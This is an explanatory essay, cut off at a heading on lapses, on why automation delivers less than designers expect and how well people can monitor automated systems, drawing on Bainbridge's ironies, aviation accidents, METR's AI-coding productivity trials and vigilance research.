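# Why automation falls short of expectations and the limits of human monitoring

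## What is left for people to do in an automated system?

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include thermostats, aircraft autopilots, the controllers that run oil refineries and programs that read X-rays. Organisations adopt automation to save labour or fuel, get steadier results or reduce human error, but someone usually stays on to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and engineers have been asking how well a person can do that job.

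In a hypothetical chemical plant, one reactor must stay within a few degrees of a target temperature. An operator once kept it there by reading a gauge and turning a cooling valve by hand. Now a controller repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with the target and moves the valve. On the night shift, a single operator sits in front of screens that cover the whole site, and on most nights nothing unusual happens.

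Definitions of automation differ on whether to include functions that people could perform but never have. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on American air traffic control, restricts the word to functions that people used to perform, so things drop out of the category as people forget having done them. The electric starter motor replaced a hand crank, but no driver now thinks of it as automation. The wider definition is more useful for the night shift, because a new plant may have had automatic controllers from its first day, and its operator may still have to do their work when they fail.

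### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the night operator's job supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and gets a summary back. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition and a loose one. Under the strict definition, people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer that closes the control loop itself. The computer senses the process, acts on it and senses the result without waiting for anybody. Under the loose definition, the computer may only condense data into a display, or turn a short command into many detailed actions without feedback. The operator may not be able to tell which of these is happening, because everything passes through the computer in each case.

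The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. In a plant, the supervisor plans what to make that night, instructs the computer by entering targets, monitors what follows, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the night to plan better. The scheme also fits very small tasks, such as a lift attendant pressing "door open" to override the automatic closing for a late passenger.

Sheridan and Hennessy count small adjustments to the targets as part of monitoring. Most of the research is narrower and concerns people watching an automated system so they can notice when it goes wrong and act.

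The National Research Council gives the usual engineering reason for keeping people in an automated system, which is that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never fail or foresee every circumstance it will meet, and people adapt better to surprises. Less flattering reasons are that automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and that the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in it.

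### Stages and levels

A machine can take over very little of a job or a great deal of it. The best-known scale for this comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale's ten levels range from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person, in the later wording that the National Research Council reprints. The right-hand column below applies them to an overheating reactor.

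| Level | What the computer does | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The operator works out a response alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the best two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Reduce the feed" |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The feed drops once the operator confirms |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The feed drops in thirty seconds without a veto |
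| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The feed drops and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator must look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The operator has no part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than it appears to. If the operator has dozed off, a level 5 computer does nothing, while a level 6 computer goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the operator can only deal with the consequences after the computer has acted.

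The scale mostly covers choosing an action and carrying it out, and leaves out the work that comes before. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the plant, instruments might collect all the readings and a program might forecast the temperature ten minutes ahead, while the operator still decides what to do and a motor turns the valve. Another plant might automate the decision as well. Researchers call the overall amount the "degree of automation", which depends on both the stages a machine covers and its authority at each.

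A system's authority in this sense is separate from how long it can work unaided. The National Research Council contrasts two ways of keeping an airliner within its safe limits of flight. Pilots of the Airbus A320 can override that protection only by switching off some of the flight control computers, whereas the Boeing 777 has "soft" limits that the crew can push through. Both systems work without continuous instruction, but they differ in how much power the crew has to overrule them.

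### Bainbridge's ironies

Stages and levels describe the machine's share of the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the work left to people. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had suffered a serious accident, and operator error was among the causes. Barry Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title as Bainbridge's paper, recalls that managers, designers and regulators then called for operators to be taken out of such systems altogether. Bainbridge explained why this would not solve the problem.

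Bainbridge writes that designers may think operators unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate them. But designers also make mistakes, and she says their errors can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this, and wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. Designers also leave operators with every task they could not think how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person or fit together. In a process plant, for example, the computer may handle normal running and shutdown, leaving the operator the harder work of managing start-up and abnormal conditions manually.

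What remains comes under two headings: monitoring, and taking over when monitoring reveals a fault. Bainbridge deals with takeover first.

Operators who take over from an automated system need skill in manual control. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few actions and the process moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. An expert knows roughly how far to turn the valve, and when, without waiting to see the effect of each turn. Bainbridge adds that people lose this judgement of size and timing when they don't use it, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Such operators turn the valve and wait, and if the temperature is not what they expected, they cannot tell whether the plant is faulty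 or the turn was wrong. The studies compared experienced people with inexperienced ones but did not follow anyone through years of monitoring, so the claim that monitoring erodes an expert's skill is an inference, though a very plausible one.

Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average at that point.

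Operators also need to know how the plant behaves so they can work out a response when no procedure covers the situation. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve what they use often and learn this kind of thing by trying it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does little. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had once run the process by hand. If that was right, a plant could look safe until those operators left and were replaced by people who had never had the practice.

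The third requirement is a current picture of the process. An operator in control keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions, such as "the second reactor is running warm and will need more cooling within the hour", rather than a list of readings. This picture takes time to build. As evidence, Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The night operator who wakes to an alarm doesn't have that time. Later researchers called this picture situation awareness, and they describe someone who no longer controls a process and has lost track of it as "out of the loop".

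Monitoring is harder than it may seem. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm must therefore detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers traditionally make operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If the reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog, the controller opens the valve a little further each night and holds the temperature at its target until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

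### The impossible task

A better alarm or a more alert operator might help with Bainbridge's earlier objections to monitoring, but her last one would apply even if the operator never tired.

Suppose a plant's computer sets feed rate, pressure and cooling together every second, using forty measurements. If engineers can fully specify how to make that decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, weighing more variables against more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this decision. If the operator overrules the computer when they disagree, the plant is again relying on the judgement that the company bought the computer to replace, but if the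 computer's decision stands, the operator's check has no effect. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The argument that this task is "impossible" does not rest on an experiment, and it shows somewhat less than that word suggests. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An operator can see that the reactor is twenty degrees too hot, or hear from a colleague on the floor that a pipe is leaking where there is no sensor, without repeating the computer's calculation. The argument is strongest when the monitor has only the evidence that the computer had, no simple test of a good result, and no time to work the problem through, as with a setting that is slightly wrong all night. Bainbridge adds that for the operator to check such decisions, the computer would have to reach them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where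 that is technically less efficient.

She also asks how the job affects the operator. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it is telling because the operators were choosing to do more work. Her explanation is that a job is one of the worst kinds when it is very boring and very responsible but offers no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility demands. There was little data on this. A preliminary study by C. L. Ekkers and colleagues in 1979 had found that operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatics. This is a correlation, and it is not evidence against automation itself.

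### The same problem in the cockpit

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA had reached much the same conclusion about aviation three years before Bainbridge's paper. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), they wrote that the question was now whether engineers should automate a given cockpit function, not whether they could. They suspected that cockpits might already be automated beyond the best level.

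Wiener and Curry credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in collisions with the ground after the US Congress required it in 1974, despite its many false alarms. Such an alarm automates monitoring, just as an autopilot automates control, and a designer can automate either one without the other. The danger of manual control is fatigue from a high workload, but when the autopilot flies and the pilot monitors it, Wiener and Curry expected boredom, complacency and a gradual loss of skill.

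In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying west near Miami on autopilot at 2,000 feet while its crew investigated a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The captain and first officer were struggling to put the bulb fitting back together. Although an altitude chime sounded, neither noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft had begun a slow descending spiral, and they flew into the ground.

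A second crash, in 1979, began with a device meant to prevent a human error. When an engine on a Nord 262 loses power at take-off, an automatic system turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the system on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also healthy. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

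Wiener and Curry chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often automation causes accidents or how many it prevents. Wiener and Curry also acknowledged that no accident report had yet named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. Their evidence of skill loss came from people involved in pilot training, including a manager who had doubled the en-route training time for first officers moving from the highly automated L-1011 to command of the older Boeing 707.

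Their paper lists as questions much of what Bainbridge would soon state as fact. How quickly do manual skills fade? Does performance fall with time on watch when monitoring requires thought, rather than just spotting a light as in most vigilance experiments? Do people detect failures better while controlling a system or while watching it? Some evidence already existed on the last question. Strauch notes that Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had found that people detected failures better when they were controlling by hand. But another experiment, which Bainbridge cites, measured overall control performance and found that manual control did better when there was a single loop to manage, while the autopilot did better in a busier cockpit simulator.

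## Why does automation deliver less than its designers expect?

Designers often estimate how much work will remain after automation by subtracting the machine's tasks from the job as people do it now. If an operator at a chemical plant spends three hours of each shift on the cooling valve, the designers expect an automatic controller to free those three hours. This estimate assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. David Woods, Sidney Dekker and Nadine Sarter, who study how people work with complex machines, call this assumption the substitution myth.

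Even when the assumption is true, a large gain at one task can mean a modest gain overall. Suppose a programmer spends half of a ten-hour day writing code and half on everything else, and a tool makes the writing eight times faster. The same day's work now takes five-eighths of an hour of writing plus the other five hours, so the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. In a note on AI researchers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a general formula for this:

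U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of time that coding took before the tool arrived, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. If more code can't make up for any of it, σ is 0 and the formula gives the 1.8 overall speed-up for the programmer. U rises to 2.2 when σ is 0.5 and to 4.5 when σ is 2. METR did not know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tested a range.

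Automating part of a job usually changes the rest of it, which is also why adding an AI adviser to a human expert does not simply add their abilities together. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how new cockpit equipment changed what pilots had to perceive and think about, and therefore how well they performed. In *Automation surprises*, Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) compared the benefits designers had promised with what operators experienced in practice, mostly in airliners.

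| What designers promised | What operators reported |
|---|---|
| The same work with better results | Different work, and different roles for people |
| Less to do | New mental work, often at the wrong time |
| Attention drawn to the right answer | More things to keep track of |
| Less to know | New knowledge and skills to acquire |
| A machine that works by itself | A machine that people must coordinate with |
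| No change in the feedback people need | A need for more feedback, of new kinds |
| Flexibility | More options and modes, and more ways to go wrong |
| Fewer human errors | New errors in the dealings between person and machine |

The right-hand column lists drawbacks but not how large they are, so it cannot show whether an airline was better off with the new cockpit. The accident figures suggest that airlines generally were. But a forecast of automation's benefits that ignores all of these drawbacks will be too high.

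### Extra work at the busiest moments

Earl Wiener warned about cockpit automation in 1980. He later studied Boeing 757 crews and coined the phrase "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work when people have little to do and adds to it when they are already busy.

His main example was the flight management computer, which flies a route that the pilots type in. It does nearly all the navigation during the cruise, when the crew would have had little to do anyway. But if an air traffic controller assigns a different runway a few minutes before landing, one pilot has to look down, find the right page on a small screen, type in the new approach and check it, while the other flies and looks out for traffic. The computer may therefore reduce the crew's average workload but increase its peak, which matters more for safety. The pilots can switch to a simpler autopilot mode and steer by turning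 a knob, but then they lose the function that was supposed to help.

Office software can add work too. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people interact with automation and asked which findings might apply to business processes such as handling orders or claims. Large companies had reported cost savings of 50%, or 3,000 working hours a month, from programs that do clerical steps. The review found that working with automation can at first take more mental effort than working without it, although the effort falls as people learn. In some cases, using a badly designed system took more effort than the time it saved was worth. Vu and colleagues add that clerical programs are hard to maintain in the long term, once staff have lost their knowledge of the process. They caution that the findings may not fully apply to offices,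 since much of the research concerns pilots and plant operators in emergencies.

Better measurements are available for programming. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms brought in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for colleagues to review. Yet Chen and Stratton found no rise that they could distinguish from zero in the number of tasks and projects the firms finished, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%.

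The missing output was held up in review. Colleagues took longer to check each submission, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for changes. Bigger tasks do not seem to be the explanation, since Chen and Stratton estimated how long each task should take and found no sign of growth. The comparison depends on early and late adopters having been on similar paths beforehand. It also averages over every programmer in a firm, including those who hardly used the tools, so it probably understates what a keen user gains.

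### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes what the same input does, such as Caps Lock on a keyboard. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and it switches between some of them without a command from the pilots, for example when the plane reaches a chosen altitude. An "automation surprise" happens when a machine does something its user did not expect, often because the user is mistaken about which mode it is in.

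On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg. Its pilots could set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and small display window for both. A button switched between the two modes. The window showed "−3.3" for a 3.3-degree descent in angle mode and "−33" for 3,300 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. The approach called for about 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots is a little under 900 feet a minute. Instead, the aircraft descended at roughly 3,300 feet a minute and hit a wooded ridge, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

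The French investigators could not establish what the pilots had done, but thought the crew had most likely meant to set an angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. A change of approach had left both pilots busy lining up with the runway, and neither reacted to the other instruments showing the steep descent. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, so that −3300 no longer looked like −3.3.

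Under this explanation, every part could have been working and the crew skilled, and the autopilot would have done exactly what it was set to do. Milder surprises were common. In a survey that Wiener ran for NASA, more than half of Boeing 757 pilots with over a year on the aircraft said that its automation still surprised them. Crews asked what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. The National Research Council links the problem to machines that can do a great deal without further instruction but give few signs of what they are doing. It calls such machines "strong but silent partners".

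Almost three decades after Strasbourg, *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still described automation surprises as a significant safety concern. The paper distinguishes two schools of thought about them. One compares an individual's thinking with a standard of how that person ought to have thought. The other looks at how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. An investigator taking the first approach to Strasbourg would ask why two trained pilots did not read the mode label, and would probably recommend more training. One taking the second would ask why such different descents looked so similar in the display window. Airbus addressed the second question by changing the display, which had the advantage of working even when a crew was busy and tired.

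### Conditions nobody planned for

Designers have to specify in advance how a machine will recognise each situation, and even sensible rules can fail. For example, to prevent pilots from reversing the engines' thrust in flight, the A320's designers had the computers block reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. The panels on the wings that help an aircraft settle and brake had a similar rule, but fast-spinning wheels also counted as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground.

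A Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The crew expected a crosswind and used the normal technique of touching down with one wing low, so one landing gear leg took the weight about nine seconds before the other. The wheels slid on the wet runway instead of spinning up. During those seconds, the computers treated the aircraft as airborne and prevented the pilots from using the thrust reversers or the wing panels that help slow it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions, and the aircraft had landed fast with a tailwind. But the pilots also lost a good part of their stopping distance because of the computers' rule for detecting a landing, on a wet runway where they needed all of it.

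The National Research Council gives one reason to expect more shortfalls when machines take over judgement as well as control: the models of human decision-making behind such systems are too simple. A designer can test every rule in the system and still be unable to estimate what the rules leave out.

### Measuring the routine cases

Tests of a new system tend to leave out the same situations that its designers overlooked. A plant might try its controller on a hundred ordinary nights and find that it holds the temperature better than any operator. This is a real benefit, but the trial would include no broken sensors or blocked pipes. The automation that most improves routine performance can also leave people worst prepared for a failure.

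Early studies of AI programming tools had a related weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which such a tool made programmers 56% faster. The task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automated tests. Few programmers do this kind of work professionally, and the tool's training data probably included many similar programs. Workplace studies reported gains of 14 to 51%, but they used measures such as lines of code, which can rise just because the code is wordier.

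### A trial with experienced programmers

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to study real tasks using a measure that extra code could not inflate. Between February and June 2025, they ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers on large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks averaging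 two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts who had read the study's details forecast larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. Afterward, the programmers estimated that AI had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance.

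More strikingly, the programmers thought AI had made them faster, even though they had logged longer times with it themselves. They were fairly good at predicting how long individual tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Screen recordings show that programmers allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown, including the programmers' long familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. These explanations are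 tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time even when the trial was run. Some programmers found working with AI less tiring, so taking longer was not necessarily worse for them.

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

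METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. The pay had also fallen, to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore left out the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Tasks had also become harder to time, because programmers would start an agent on one job and do something else while it ran.

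METR's later work suggests much larger gains, though neither of these two studies repeats the 2025 trial's comparison of work with and without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt such self-reports, and METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 did not slow people down, Fable 5 made them at least 1.8 times faster at this task than they would have been without AI. However, the task had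 a clear score, and much of the checking that slowed the programmers in the 2025 trial concerned standards that no score captures.

### The record of the airliner

Airliners have had automation for longer than almost any other product, and its benefits there are hard to dispute. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets and a few others into four generations by their cockpit technology. The table gives each generation's latest ten-year average per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that leaves the aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing.

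| Generation | What was new | Fatal accidents | Hull losses | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | Early 1980s |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 | Late 2000s |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computers that carry the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

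Better machines explain only part of the drop from 2.45 to 0.04. The older jets flew when radar, weather forecasts and training were worse. Airbus itself credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology, and does not say how much each contributed.

Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, because both rates cover the ten years to 2025. Generation 4 jets had about 70% fewer fatal accidents per flight. That is probably close to the most that this step in automation achieved, since the newer jets also differ in age, other equipment and the airlines that fly them. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the less automated group's rate includes two crashes in 2018 and 2019 in which an automatic system, acting on data from one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The figures leave out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators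 have not yet settled the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate by only about 0.01. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, as its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

The case for automation is stronger for particular kinds of accident. Airbus' *Accident Rates* finds that the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3, and attributes much of this to better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91% from generation 3 to generation 4, partly because computers hold the newer aircraft within safe limits, according to Airbus. Generation 4 jets had no fatal accident of this kind in the last decade. Both percentages compare averages over each generation's whole life, so they include some of the general improvement over time. But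 the new equipment was meant to prevent these kinds of accident, so the falls are better evidence for automation than a fall in total accidents would be.

So automation accounts for a substantial share of the improvement, but nobody can derive a percentage from these figures. Terrain warnings and flight limits may have done so well because the machine monitors the people. The pilots fly or manage the autopilot, and the system steps in when the aircraft gets into danger. Partial driving automation reverses those roles by steering and controlling speed while the driver must watch the road throughout, and it has not yet brought a comparable fall in crashes.

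## How long can a person watch for a rare event?

Bainbridge took her half-hour figure for effective watching from Norman Mackworth's experiments. His results do not show that attention fails at thirty minutes, although people still quote the figure as a human limit.

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on tank crews, they missed more and more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem.

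### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a dull display in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal jumps, one each second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to report each double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in 30 minutes. At either rate, no more than one jump in a hundred was a double jump.

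In the two-hour version, Mackworth's volunteers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then about 74%, 73% and 72% in the next three. Most of the decline came between the first half-hour and the second.

The half-hour limit is partly a result of Mackworth averaging his results over thirty-minute periods. The earliest decline his figures could show was between the first period and the second. If detection had begun to fall after five minutes, the four averages would have been much the same.

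Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that averaging detection rates over 10 to 30 minutes hides the period when they change fastest. He pooled 37 studies from the previous two decades that used simple visual signals. The results looked close to random scatter when he plotted them together, but a pattern appeared once he grouped the studies by how well people did at the start. On average, detection fell by about ten percentage points, with half of that loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

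This is the best early test of the half-hour claim, but it is rough. Teichner drew his curves by eye. Few of the studies had measured how well people could see the signals before the watch began, so he used the best score from the first thirty minutes as the starting level. A best score is partly luck, so later scores tend to be lower even if attention has not slipped. Losses also varied widely around the average. People who started above 90% fell towards 70%, while the group that started between 30% and 39% showed no loss. Losses were much larger when people had to follow a smoothly sweeping clock hand, but Teichner attributed these to tired eyes and left them out of his average.

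*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals detected falls from roughly 85% to 75%. The other two start around 70% and end a little above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and the term also covers slower responses to rare signals as the watch goes on.

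In some tasks, detection declines much sooner. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, he found a decline from the first signal onwards. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, report that detection drops within three minutes in a task where people watch a stream of pictures and respond when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest. But J. A. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although their observers missed many signals throughout.

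How long a person can watch for a rare event depends on the task. On a simple display, most of the decline in detection happens in roughly the first thirty minutes, and performance then levels off. The half-hour rule is too generous for fast and difficult tasks, and it overstates how much performance usually suffers in the second hour.

### Two ways to miss a signal

A falling detection rate does not show why signals are being missed. Suppose the night operator at the chemical plant is watching a pressure trace for a small dip that means a pump is failing. The trace wobbles constantly, and some harmless wobbles look like the dip. An operator who misses a real dip may have failed to tell it from a harmless wobble, or may have seen something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting.

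Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these possibilities. It needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that the amounts for signals and for non-signals follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the observer says "signal" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Then:

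d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the signal and non-signal curves, and it measures how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. It is zero for an unbiased observer and rises as the observer gets more cautious.

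Early in the shift, the operator reports 80% of real dips and 5% of harmless wobbles. Because z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.49 and c is 0.40. The table compares this with two ways the hit rate might later fall to 60%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, mostly more cautious | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Later, less sensitive | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

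An operator who has become more cautious reports dips less often, so hits and false alarms both fall. An operator who has become less sensitive still mistakes wobbles for dips as often as before, but misses twice as many real dips. The criterion, c, also rises in that row, even though the operator is no stricter about wobbles than at the start. This is because c measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves, and when the curves move closer together, the midpoint shifts while the cutoff stays where it was.

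### Caution or loss of sensitivity?

Psychologists have disagreed about which row of the table describes a real watch since they first applied the theory. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became more cautious with time but did not lose sensitivity. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, reported a clear loss of sensitivity. Their evidence is strong because they found the loss even with a forced choice, in which observers must pick one of the options offered and so cannot miss the signal through caution.

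The speed of the task explained part of the disagreement. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen for targets in a stream of sounds, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone in a burst of noise. Others heard a repeated tone and listened for a slightly louder one, which meant remembering the normal loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell with time in all four combinations of speed and task, as they would if people grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

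In *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance*, Judi See and colleagues (1995) found the loss to be much more common than that. They combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, and sensitivity fell in the large majority. Klein and Feltmate report that the average effect was 0.73 in See and colleagues' standardised units, and the median was 0.55. The effect depended heavily on the task. When people had to compare physical signals with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

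Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016), in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, argued that many reported losses of sensitivity came from the way sensitivity is calculated. Most people in vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms. When they become more cautious, they detect fewer targets, but their false alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the calculation can show a loss of sensitivity that didn't occur.

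For example, suppose an observer sees 200 non-signals in each half of a session and never gives a false alarm. The formula cannot use a rate of zero, so the researcher substitutes a small value, say 0.001, for both halves. If hits then drop from 90% to 75%, d′ appears to fall from 4.37 to 3.76. But the observer's sensitivity may not have changed. The true false-alarm rate may instead have fallen from six in ten thousand to less than one in ten thousand, a change too small to detect with only 200 non-signals in each half.

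To get round this, Thomson and colleagues included words that observers could plausibly mistake for targets. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the stream also included lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when Thomson and colleagues calculated d′ from all the words, but when they used only the targets and lures, they found that people had become more cautious and no less sensitive.

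Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had neglected other research, including work on how observers form expectations about the signals. They argued that the 42 pooled studies Thomson and colleagues had cited still showed that sensitivity falls in some tasks. They added that a false-alarm rate of zero distorts the criterion as well as d′, since both are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so critics cannot use it to reject one measure and keep the other. That is correct, but it also weakens the case for sensitivity loss, because the pooled studies may have had the same problem. A large data set supports this concern: according to Klein and Feltmate, when Fernando Luna and colleagues tested people online and in the laboratory, sensitivity appeared to fall only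 among those whose false alarms were near zero to begin with.

### Lapses

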